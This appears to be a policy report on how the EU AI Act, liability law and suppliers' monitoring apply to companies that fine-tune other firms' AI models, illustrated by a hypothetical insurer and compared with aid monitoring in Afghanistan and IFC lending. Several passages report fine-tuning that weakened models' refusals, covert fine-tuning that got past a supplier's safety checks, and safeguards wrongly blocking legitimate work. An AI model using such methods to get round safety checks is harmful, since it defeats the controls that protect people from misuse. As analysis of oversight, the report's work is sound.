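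When a company buys hosted fine-tuning, as Pellworth does, it is also somewhat unclear whether the company or the host is the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and considers control of the weights an important factor. Pellworth chooses the training data, but the host keeps the weights. If Pellworth did count as a provider, keeping the model in-house wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission treats internal use that affects people's rights as placing the model on the market.

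A company whose modification exceeds the threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified model.

A company can become a model's provider even without modifying the model. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but a customer still builds it into a system for the EU market, the Commission regards the customer as the model's provider. Companies that adapt a foreign model therefore have reason to check its licence for such an exclusion before working out whether the compute they use makes them providers.

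The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. They do not seem to have been revised in 2026. Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for them, but the official text is from 18 July 2025, and the European Commission's online summary, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no later version. The important change came before publication, when the Commission raised the threshold for identifying a general-purpose model from 10²² FLOP in the consultation draft to 10²³ in the final version, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

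### Testing for consequences as well as compute

The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that such a large modification will probably change the model significantly. This may well be right, but that doesn't mean smaller modifications are harmless. In experiments, fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute weakened refusals and caused emergent misalignment.

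Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by how severe, how likely and how easy to detect they are. A company would apply the test to every modification, and if it found a major new risk, it would become a model provider regardless of the compute used.

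They considered two simpler rules. One would treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless tests showed that the risks had not materially changed, which fits the evidence on safety but would burden small companies. The other would use only a compute threshold, which is easy to apply but would not cover changes to prompts, filters or connected databases, because these involve no retraining.

Under the combined test, a company that fine-tunes a model on well-curated industrial data would not normally become a provider, but one that uses data with a known serious bias would. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would be acceptable, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could trigger a provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg are more lenient towards a maintenance assistant that uses outdated manuals, even though its errors could kill a worker. They argue that the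 fault is in the system rather than the model, that the tests for systemic-risk models would probably miss it, and that liability law gives the company a better incentive to fix it.

Pellworth is nowhere near the compute threshold, but Hacker and Holweg's test could give a different result. Their examples of a substantial modification include fine-tuning on skewed demographic data that leads to discrimination in housing or car insurance. If Pellworth's old settlements disadvantage people in one district, and the district's residents differ demographically from other policyholders, Pellworth could well become a model provider under this test.

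But Pellworth doesn't know about the discount hidden in its data, so its staff, who would do the scanning, would probably describe the data as ordinary claims. Emergent misalignment would be even harder to anticipate from the data. A company also has a financial reason to conclude that its modification poses no major risk. Consequence scanning examines the right thing, unlike the compute test, but it depends much more on the company's honesty and imagination. An outsider with the training records can check the compute test's result.

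Provider status may also be a poor remedy. Pellworth would have to write technical documentation and a copyright policy, but neither would show that it was underpaying claims in one district. Only the duties for systemic-risk models require serious safety evaluation, and those duties concern much larger dangers. A major risk found by scanning would be a good reason to require tests of the adapted system, but a weaker reason to treat an insurer as though it had built a general-purpose model.

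The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the compute threshold, but it expects the number to grow. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that OpenAI may have used 40% of the total training compute for its o1 model after the initial stage. That would be two-thirds of the compute used in the initial stage, so a downstream company that used proportionally as much to modify someone else's base model would be well over the threshold.

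The section on modifiers in the final guidelines also omits a safeguard from the consultation draft. Hacker and Holweg describe it as a second trigger, for a modification that pushes a model's combined compute above 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They supported it because it prevented companies from dividing development among themselves to avoid the systemic-risk duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is above 10²⁵, but the second company has added only 22% to the original compute. Without the second trigger, the Commission would have to rely on its broader criterion of a significant change in capability or systemic risk.

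### Who compensates the people harmed

A company can comply with the AI Act and still owe compensation. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer and be liable for defects in the part it changed. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It doesn't cover an insurance payment that is too low, so Pellworth's policyholder would have to rely on her contract or on national law.

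Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that anyone who becomes a provider by substantially modifying a model also counts as a manufacturer. However, the Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a court could hold a company liable as a manufacturer even if its fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the original compute.

National law on negligence and discrimination covers many of the remaining harms. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions were defamatory. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to companies that fine-tune generative models. They propose dividing responsibility by comparing the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier would be liable. If the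 original developer and the modifier both contributed, each may be liable for the whole loss.

### Who supervises whom

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendment, it also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems that a company or corporate group builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and certain systems from financial institutions.

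National authorities supervise most other systems, including those that downstream companies build on another company's model. They also supervise most deployers. If Pellworth's staff use ChatGPT as sold, the AI Office oversees OpenAI and a national authority oversees Pellworth. If Pellworth builds its own system on an OpenAI model, the AI Office oversees only the model.

The AI Office's powers over AI systems allow it to enter business premises, copy records, demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect the same day.

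Cases that involve both levels are harder. Suppose Pellworth's system starts rejecting valid claims after the developer updates the model. The national authority can examine Pellworth's records, but the explanation may be in the developer's records. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model, the Act lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Pellworth's system isn't high-risk, so the authority can't make this request. If the authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A supplier's routine update could easily have changed the model again by then.

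### Other countries and the US states

Few governments outside the EU place binding duties on model developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. It covered four kinds of provision: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required a model developer to evaluate its model.

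Where binding duties exist, they usually fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and companies that already have a regulator. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. In many countries, a company like Pellworth would therefore answer mainly to its insurance supervisor, under rules written for insurance. That supervisor can judge whether a settlement is fair, but may have no right to information from the model's developer. The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and it counts provisions but doesn't measure how well they are enforced.

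The mapping excludes the United States, which has no general federal AI statute, though Hacker and Holweg note that ordinary negligence and product-liability law still apply there. California has concentrated on developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, its Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and ties its duties to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only a little over a third of California's. Pellworth's use of the model would be too ordinary to fall under either set of rules for frontier developers.

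Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, covered companies that use AI in important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, loans and insurance. As enacted, it required them to manage the risk of discrimination, carry out impact assessments, tell people about the system and let them appeal adverse decisions. These duties would depend on how the deployer used the system, regardless of how much compute it used. In 2025 legislators postponed the duties to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further changes, so the original text isn't a safe guide to what a Colorado company must do now.

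## Should regulators supervise downstream companies directly or through the model's developer?

Under the AI Act, Pellworth has few duties for its home-insurance system, and the AI Office supervises only the model inside it. A legislator who wanted closer control could place new duties on Pellworth or make the developer limit what its customers do with the model. Williams and colleagues compare these approaches with a third, in which the government adds no binding rules and relies on voluntary guidance and liability law. They recommend that governments issue guidance now and require developers to plan for what customers may do to a model. If modified models caused enough harm, governments would also place duties directly on a small group of downstream companies.

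### Duties on the downstream company

A regulator with direct authority over Pellworth could order it to put the claims handler back or recalculate old settlements. The model's developer cannot do either. Direct rules also show well-meaning companies what they have to check. Even a light duty such as registration would give regulators a better idea of who modifies models.

Supervising downstream companies directly is difficult mainly because there are so many of them. Bertuzzi (2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, thought the AI Office was unlikely to have the capacity to monitor everyone who fine-tunes a model. He expected it to concentrate on the top developers and look at downstream companies only when something went wrong, or perhaps to examine samples of fine-tuned models. Compliance costs also burden small firms most. Williams and colleagues expect some of these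 firms to leave the market and others to ignore the rules if they think enforcement is unlikely. If thousands of companies had to write safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its use), there might also not be enough people able to write or check them.

A regulator can narrow the group of downstream companies it supervises directly, but every criterion for doing so has drawbacks. A company's revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, and the amount of fine-tuning data is only a little better. Testing the modified model for dangerous capabilities would track some risks well, but this can happen only after the company has made the modification, and someone has to run the tests.

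The argument that there are too many downstream companies to supervise directly is weaker for companies like Pellworth that already have a sectoral supervisor, because giving that supervisor clearer instructions about AI would not increase the number of companies any regulator has to supervise.

### Duties on the developer

Few companies train frontier models, and those that do have money and technical staff. Many already monitor their customers and restrict what those customers may do, so a law could build on these practices and extend them to developers that take fewer precautions. Williams and colleagues also propose that developers investigate, before releasing a model, which modifications could make it dangerous. A developer could then leave a safety margin, which the paper calls a buffer. For example, if customers will probably add a search tool that makes the model better at chemistry,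 the developer should judge the model's safety as though it already had that tool.

A regulator that supervises downstream companies only through the developer has no direct power over the company that creates the danger. It can fine the developer for poor monitoring, but the customer's system may keep running. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune on data that the law forbids the parent company to use, although the law could prevent this by holding whoever has economic control responsible.

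Published weights are a bigger problem, because the developer cannot monitor a downloaded model or take it back. Partnership on AI suggests that developers publish a licence forbidding harmful uses and make people accept it before downloading, but concedes that such a licence may be hard to enforce. The licence would probably influence Pellworth, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, much more than an anonymous fraudster.

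A developer that answers for its customers' conduct also has a reason to forbid more than it needs to. Some limits, though, would accomplish very little. One of the paper's examples is a cap on fine-tuning at 10% of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, Pellworth could use about 1,500 times as much compute as it does now before reaching the cap, and experiments have weakened models' refusals with far less compute than the cap allows.

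### Guidance and liability law

Liability law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, because it imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. This duty costs a company little until someone is hurt. Williams and colleagues think it may suit downstream companies particularly well, because the risks of a specialised modification can be easier to foresee. An insurer, for example, should find it easier than the model's developer to foresee underpaid claims.

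But compensation comes only after the harm, and only to people who can prove their case. A policyholder who suspected an error would have to show that Pellworth had been careless and that its carelessness had reduced her payment, while Pellworth held nearly all the evidence. The sum might be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The paper mentions that courts could presume the company was responsible unless it proved otherwise, but a policyholder who never suspects an error will not sue.

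Pellworth's contract with its supplier may also include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. If Pellworth gave the indemnity, it would pay even for faults in the original model, and the developer would have less reason to prevent them. An indemnity from the developer would weaken Pellworth's motive to test.

Voluntary guidance is quick to issue and lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory. The paper suggests that downstream companies choose only models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents, and that they hold back a modified model until they have reduced any unacceptable risk. Developers should warn a customer whose modification appears to have increased risk. Courts may later treat such guidance as evidence of what reasonable care involves, which gives it some force, but small companies with no compliance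 staff may never read it.

### How suppliers control their customers

Developers screen customers most closely when the model is dangerous. Only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI grants access to its cybersecurity models in tiers, and its *Cybersecurity checks* says that an approval covers a particular person or service, project and model. For individual applicants, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the things to check.

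Ordinary business customers face much less. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires first-time customers of Anthropic's models to submit a usage form. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some Claude users for government identity documents. However, a brief news summary, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), says the requirement excludes corporate clients and API users. If that is right, most downstream companies are exempt.

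Some suppliers check fine-tuning twice. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and other older models, describes an automatic scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds too much of this content, the training job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI's *Safety checks* likewise stated in June 2026 that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Pellworth's underpaid settlements contain no violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness of the kind scanned for, or self-harm, so they would almost certainly pass.

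Once a system is running, the supplier can monitor its traffic. The current version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error message and a warning email, and OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Customers can attach a code to each of their own users so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Suspicious cybersecurity requests can lead to a temporary loss of access, which customers can appeal.

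Many companies buy models through a cloud host, which then does most of the monitoring. Microsoft reviews samples of suspicious traffic. The European cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets different rules for different models.

| Service | What the host may keep | Who or what reviews it | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed OpenAI models on AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers can ask for no retention |
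| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on AWS | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS may have people review flagged traffic | No retention for eligible customers until the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI and other models that Microsoft hosts directly | Samples of suspicious traffic, for human review | Automated systems and authorised Microsoft staff | Approved customers avoid storage and human review |

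Neither host passes customers' prompts and answers to the developer under these terms. A law requiring companies to monitor use would therefore have to cover hosts as well as developers, or it would miss much of the market. Developers may still learn something from summary data, since the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share classifier statistics with them. It also allowed AWS to question a customer about its use of a model and suspend a customer that did not respond.

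Licence terms can be stricter than the law. AWS warns public-sector customers that some developers limit automated decision-making and profiling, and that only some of these limits have an exception process. Pellworth may therefore be breaking its supplier's terms when it removes the handler from small claims, even if it complies with the AI Act. The supplier would probably not find out, because small approved claims look the same whether or not a person checks them.

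### Evidence that the controls work

Suppliers describe their controls in detail but seldom publish how much abuse the controls catch or how many innocent customers they block. Independent results are mixed. OpenAI's controls did well in Fraser and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 got past them. Early work by Stanford HAI also found that safeguards could be weakened by training examples that a content filter would not flag as harmful.

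Developers also block legitimate work by mistake. Examples are easy to find, but it is hard to tell how common they are. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards sometimes flag legitimate work. On its customer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes training data that OpenAI refused although its public filter had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset passed the safety check and later failed it with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had issued a fix. These posts are anecdotes, but if the second is accurate, whether the dataset passed depended partly on when the customer submitted it.

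Most of Pellworth's risks would remain even if its suppliers detected everything they look for. They look for weapons, hacking, abuse and breaches of their terms, and none of them compares an insurance payment with the cost of repairing a roof. Supplier monitoring can support the oversight of severe misuse, where the warning signs are often in the requests themselves, but it is a poor substitute for an insurance supervisor.

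### Privacy and power over customers

A supplier has to read what its customers send to monitor use, and Pellworth sends names, addresses, photographs of people's homes and accounts of burglaries. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic also applied the rule on other companies' clouds, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode no-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* reported that, at launch, AWS customers could use the models only if they agreed to share their data outside AWS's security boundary.

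Large customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and the company dropped it in less than three months. Under the new arrangement, the monitoring data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. OpenAI had announced its own system a month earlier, which monitors for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

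Better engineering may therefore reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy. But Anthropic had introduced data retention to defend against misuse and cyberattacks, then gave way to commercial pressure. A government that relied on suppliers' monitoring would have to set a minimum requirement itself, or the biggest customers could negotiate the monitoring away. It would also have to decide who may access the stored data, since an investigator gains little from records that only the company under investigation controls.

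Suppliers can also disrupt a customer's business for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which it barred new organisations from using in May 2026. Existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 2027, though the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4.1 would shut down in January 2027. If Pellworth had tuned that model, it would have three months to find a replacement, test it and retrain its staff. It might well choose an open-weight model next time, and then no supplier would be monitoring it.

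Screening by one company can send customers to a competitor. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information that he lost access to Anthropic's coding tool after it announced its identity policy, though he didn't know whether the policy was the cause. Within days he was using the equivalent from OpenAI, which also bars customers in China but did not ask for identity documents. Applying the same legal requirements to every supplier the law can reach would make switching among them less useful.

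### Three questions for choosing whom to supervise

Williams and colleagues sketch a rule for selecting the few downstream companies that might need direct duties. It applies only to companies that modify a model already subject to regulation, because its purpose is to reinforce the rules for developers. Such a company is covered if it intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if it has other reason to believe that its modification could create unacceptable risk. Possible reasons include an explicit warning from the developer, a large increase in the model's ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of compute.

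A covered company would have to register and show either that its changes do not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it has reduced the risk, for instance by confining the model to a restricted environment.

Suppose the developer of Pellworth's model is regulated because the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Pellworth fine-tuned the model on ordinary claims and did not mean to alter any safeguard. The developer has given no warning, and the model has become better at settling claims but not at anything dangerous. The paper suggests that a compute criterion might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model, which here is 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 400 times what Pellworth used. Pellworth is therefore outside the rule. Its decision to let the system pay claims without a handler is also outside the rule, because the handler was Pellworth's own safeguard, not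 the developer's, and a wrongly paid claim is hardly the kind of unacceptable risk the rule is meant to address.

The answer would be different if the model kept refusing to discuss how a house fire started and Pellworth's engineers added training examples to stop the refusals. They would then have altered a safeguard on purpose. If the change were significant, Pellworth would have to show that its model doesn't also tell anyone who asks how to commit arson. That seems a reasonable requirement.

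However, the word "knowingly" gives companies a reason not to test their models. A company that finds through testing that harmless training has weakened its model's refusals may have to register if it deploys the model anyway, while a company that never tests can honestly say it didn't know. The paper accepts that its rule leaves companies to judge their own modifications, and regards this flexibility as necessary because modifications vary so much. A regulator could keep the flexibility but remove the incentive to avoid testing by treating every company as if it knew what a standard refusal test would have revealed.

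The opening question also excludes some risky models. If the law regulates only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the maker of an unsafe medical version of a small open model would never reach the question about safeguards. A health regulator would have to deal with that model under other rules.

### Chemicals, drugs and aircraft

Regulators already oversee other products that one company makes and another alters or uses. The best precedent for customer screening is the EU's rules on chemicals that can be made into explosives, such as ammonium nitrate. According to Williams and colleagues, suppliers must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions. A host that sells access to a frontier model could do much the same. Screening works less well for model weights because, unlike fertiliser, they can be copied, so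 one legitimate customer can give them to everybody. Screening is also meant to detect bad intentions, so it would not catch Pellworth, which has none. For careless or uninformed customers, a closer precedent is the US requirement that makers of food additives tell food producers how to use them within safe limits.

The maker of a generic drug has to show regulators that its product is equivalent to the original. In the United States, this includes showing that it has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. One proposal is that a company could similarly show that its modified model meets the original's safety benchmarks. This works for refusals, which Pellworth can test on both versions, but it can't be the whole test, because a company adapts a model to make it behave differently. The rules for changing an approved medicine fit better. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make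 minor changes by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a major change that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. However, those rules apply to medicines that a regulator has already approved, and the AI Act doesn't require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model.

Aviation offers the strongest support for placing duties directly on downstream companies. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires testing how the change affects the whole aircraft. An extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. Regulators classify a change by its effect on factors such as weight, balance and structural strength, whether or not the company suspected a danger. This makes the aviation rules stricter than the proposed rule for AI, which depends on such suspicion. But the aviation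 rules rely on decades of knowledge about what makes an aircraft unsafe, and nobody has equally dependable knowledge about language models.

The list would be shorter and easier to write for an insurance system. A supervisor could classify a change as major if it affects who gets paid, how much they get, or whether a person checks the decision. Pellworth could then reword a prompt for clarity without telling anyone. But it would have to test the complete system on past claims and show its supervisor the results before connecting the system to the payments software and removing the handler.

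## What has development aid learned about monitoring work done by others?

A government that funds a clinic in another country usually pays a contractor, which pays a local firm to build it. If the area is remote or dangerous, nobody from the government may ever see the building. Donors have therefore had to judge work they could not watch, and auditors and researchers have recorded how well they did it. Anyone overseeing Pellworth has much the same problem, and also depends mostly on what the companies in the chain report.

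The aid studies are not about AI, so we can only infer how they apply to AI companies. Two differences limit the comparison. A donor can refuse the next payment, whereas an AI regulator usually pays for nothing and needs a legal power to obtain records or stop a system. On the other hand, somebody has to travel to a road to inspect it, while software can log every decision it makes, and a tester with access can run a copy as often as necessary.

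### Contracts that met their targets in Afghanistan

By 2021 the United States had appropriated more than $144 billion for rebuilding Afghanistan, and contractors and non-governmental organisations carried out much of the work. Congress set up an independent agency, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), to check this spending. SIGAR reviewed two decades of monitoring in *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021).

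The title refers to projects that deliver everything in the contract without serving their purpose. USAID, the US aid agency, ran a project to reduce opium poppy growing by developing other sources of income. Partway through, the project dropped the indicators that directly concerned poppy growing. It could then have met all its remaining targets even if farmers had planted more poppies. In education, agencies claimed success based on exaggerated enrolment figures, although far fewer children were probably attending school.

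SIGAR gives several reasons for this. Agencies tended to measure what was easy to count, and pressure to show progress discouraged candid reporting. Monitors also concentrated on individual projects and rarely asked whether the strategy behind them made sense, so a well-run project could count as a success even if its basic assumption was wrong. There were too few staff to do much better. In 2011, USAID would have had to move almost all of its overseas staff to Afghanistan to match the US government's average ratio of contracting officers to dollars spent.

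Those staff could seldom visit the projects anyway. Travel had been dangerous since at least 2003, and it became harder as American troops left and took their transport and medical evacuation with them. USAID came to rely more on third-party monitoring, in which a donor hires an outside organisation to check work that its own staff cannot see. The monitors brought back photographs, dates and satellite coordinates. They could confirm that a building existed or count the signatures on an attendance sheet, but they couldn't tell whether the people at a training session had learned anything. A senior official at an Afghan organisation that carried out projects called the monitoring "form filling", but SIGAR considers it useful for verifying basic outputs if it is managed carefully.

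The monitoring reports were not always reliable, even on basic facts. During a SIGAR audit in 2012, the contractor on one USAID project reported allegations that employees had falsified monitoring and site-visit reports.

USAID's most ambitious attempt, the Monitoring Support Program, covered 56 projects and divided the country among three monitoring contractors, so three monitors could visit the same national project. USAID and the organisations running the projects also spent much time agreeing on what data to collect. USAID ended the programme in August 2017, three years early, and later put the whole country under a single arrangement.

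Another plan, from 2014, was to compare five sources of information on each project: visits by US officials, reports from the organisation doing the work, feedback from the Afghan government and other donors, accounts from local groups and beneficiaries, and independent monitors. The design was sensible, but USAID's inspector general found in 2015 that only one of 127 contracts, grants and agreements had used it as intended. The database could not hold all the information, the technical offices had little guidance on which sources to combine, and the team meant to analyse the results had too much other work.

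Third-party monitoring worked better in health care. From the early years of reconstruction, the Afghan health ministry and its donors paid Johns Hopkins University and an Indian research institute to monitor basic health services in every province. The monitors scored each province on 29 indicators, including the views of patients and staff and the quality of care. The ministry used the scores to see which provinces and medical conditions needed attention, and to help decide whether to pay a bonus or end a contract. But the scorecard contained little about whether people became healthier, and the ministry couldn't tell from it why one province did worse than another.

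USAID left it to the organisations running its projects, and to outside monitors, to judge whether a site was accessible and stable enough to work in. SIGAR checked these judgements without visiting any sites. It asked five USAID offices which districts their partners were working in, then compared the answers with a military assessment of who controlled each district. Several projects were in districts that the military had classed as under insurgent control or influence. The assessment was five months old, so it did not prove that this was still the case, but USAID had not identified the possibility through its own monitoring.

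An auditor checking Pellworth could easily repeat the Afghan monitors' mistake. She might confirm that a handler approved every payment, that the handlers attended their training and that the model passed its refusal test. All of this could be true while Pellworth underpaid policyholders in one district. She would have a big advantage over a monitor in Afghanistan, because she could examine the record of every claim without leaving her office. But the record would only show what the system proposed and what the handler clicked, not what it cost to mend the roof. To find the underpayments, she would have to do roughly what SIGAR did and compare Pellworth's records with information from elsewhere, such as local builders' prices.

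The divided monitoring of Afghan projects also resembles the supervision of adapted AI, which is split between suppliers, sectoral supervisors and the AI Office. USAID could solve its coordination problem by replacing three contractors with one, because it was paying all of them. No single AI overseer can replace the others, so legislators would have to decide who leads an investigation and who must hand over information.

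### Field staff's judgement

If targets can mislead, a donor could give its staff in the country more freedom to decide what a project needs. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines when this works by comparing more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies, some of which give field staff wide discretion while others manage them closely from headquarters. It also compares US and British projects in Liberia and South Africa. Discretion helped most where conditions were unpredictable and where results were hard to measure. Tight control suits a project to deliver a fixed quantity of goods better than a project to reform a ministry, because headquarters can measure deliveries more easily than the quality of administration.

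Nobody randomly assigned projects to strict or flexible agencies, so the agencies may also differ in other ways that affect their results. They may also rate success by slightly different standards. Still, Honig's conclusion fits SIGAR's account of Afghanistan, where working conditions were extremely unpredictable and officials collected large quantities of data but learned little from it.

For AI, this is a reason to give a supervisor's inspectors some freedom. A fixed test can adequately check whether Pellworth's model refuses to help with fraud, but it is harder to measure whether the model settles claims fairly. An experienced inspector who notices an odd run of settlements should be able to investigate without waiting for an indicator to cross a threshold.

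It is a much weaker argument for trusting Pellworth's own judgement. An aid agency and its field staff broadly want the same clinic to work, but an insurer saves money when it underpays a claim. Pellworth's claims handlers know the policies and the neighbourhoods, and a handler who can override the system may catch a mistake that no test would have covered. But the model learned its discount from settlements those same handlers made.

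### A lender that could not see its clients' borrowers

Development banks are sometimes one step further removed from the people they affect. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private business, puts much of its money into commercial banks, insurers and private equity funds. These clients then finance other businesses, which may include power plants and mines. IFC has promised to do no harm to people or the environment, but the businesses its clients finance might pollute a river or force a village to move. IFC relies on each client to check these businesses through an environmental and social management system, made up of policies, procedures and staff.

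By 2011 such investments made up over 40% of IFC's portfolio, but IFC's independent watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), had received only one eligible complaint about them. This did not reassure CAO, because people living near a mine were unlikely to know that the bank lending to the mine had borrowed from IFC. CAO therefore began an audit without waiting for them to complain.

According to CAO's case summary, *Multi-Regional*, the auditors identified 844 investments and selected 188 of them, involving 63 clients. Three outside experts read IFC's files, interviewed its staff about 50 of the clients and met 37 members of the clients' staff. They found that IFC had mostly followed its procedures but had no method for determining whether the management systems it required were preventing harm or improving conditions among the clients' borrowers.

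For some investments, IFC did not even know in detail where its money had gone. It had only totals collected by the client, based mainly on the size of the loans, according to a passage from the audit quoted in *World Bank Audit Questions Transparency of IFC Lending* (2013). The experts also judged whether environmental and social performance had improved. *IFC oblivious to impact of lending to financial sector* (2013), an article by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, reports that they found no improvement at IFC's client in about 30% of the investments, and none among the client's borrowers in about 60% of cases. A business that hasn't improved isn't necessarily doing harm, but the difference between the two figures suggests that a bank can adopt better procedures without much changing at the businesses it finances.

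CAO returned to the subject in 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2025. IFC disputed many of the 2017 findings, arguing that CAO had used an unrepresentative sample and the wrong benchmarks. CAO (2025) reviewed 25 investments made between mid-2016 and mid-2022. It deliberately chose a large share of high-risk ones, so the results don't describe IFC's whole portfolio. IFC declined interviews about five of the investments and answered questions in writing instead.

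IFC had 30 full-time environmental and social staff for its investments through financial intermediaries in 2025, up from 14 in 2011, and CAO found that supervision had improved. People affected by clients' borrowers had also become more likely to complain, with 31 eligible complaints since 2012. But IFC's annual investment through intermediaries had more than doubled between the financial years 2013 and 2024, to over $10 billion. By January 2025 it had more than 1,000 of these investments active, or over 33 for each specialist, and each client might be financing many businesses.

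In most cases where IFC's stricter standards applied, its files still didn't contain enough information about what was happening at the businesses its clients financed. Many clients had done their own checks by filling in a checklist. Action plans often required a product, such as a staff training plan, but no evidence that the staff could then do the job. IFC also tended to confirm that a client had a complaints procedure without finding out whether it worked.

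#### Where IFC could see more

Private equity funds were one of two kinds of investment in CAO's sample for which IFC had much better information. IFC usually had the right to review a fund's environmental and social checks on its first three investments and on every high-risk one, and the funds reported on how individual businesses were performing. The sample included only three such funds, and a fund typically has fewer businesses to report on than a large bank, so IFC could not necessarily supervise every client this closely.

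The other was loans for climate projects, which clients reported one by one, so IFC could trace its money. IFC had begun to limit most of its bank loans to a stated purpose, such as lending to small businesses owned by women, and CAO examined eight of these. Six were for small businesses, and clients reported totals for them that mixed eligible borrowers with larger companies. CAO found no case in which a bank had clearly misused the money, but IFC couldn't have shown that the banks had used it properly.

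Both examples suggest that an overseer should ask for individual records and secure the right to see them before the activity starts. The supervisor of an insurer like Pellworth could request a sample of claims showing the district, the repair estimate and the sum paid, rather than annual totals. Pellworth should be able to provide this easily, because its software uses most of the information to settle claims. A supervisor who only confirmed that Pellworth had risk-management procedures on paper would be in IFC's position in 2012. She would know that Pellworth had a procedure for detecting unfair settlements, but not whether Pellworth had detected any.

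#### Restricting what the lender has to check

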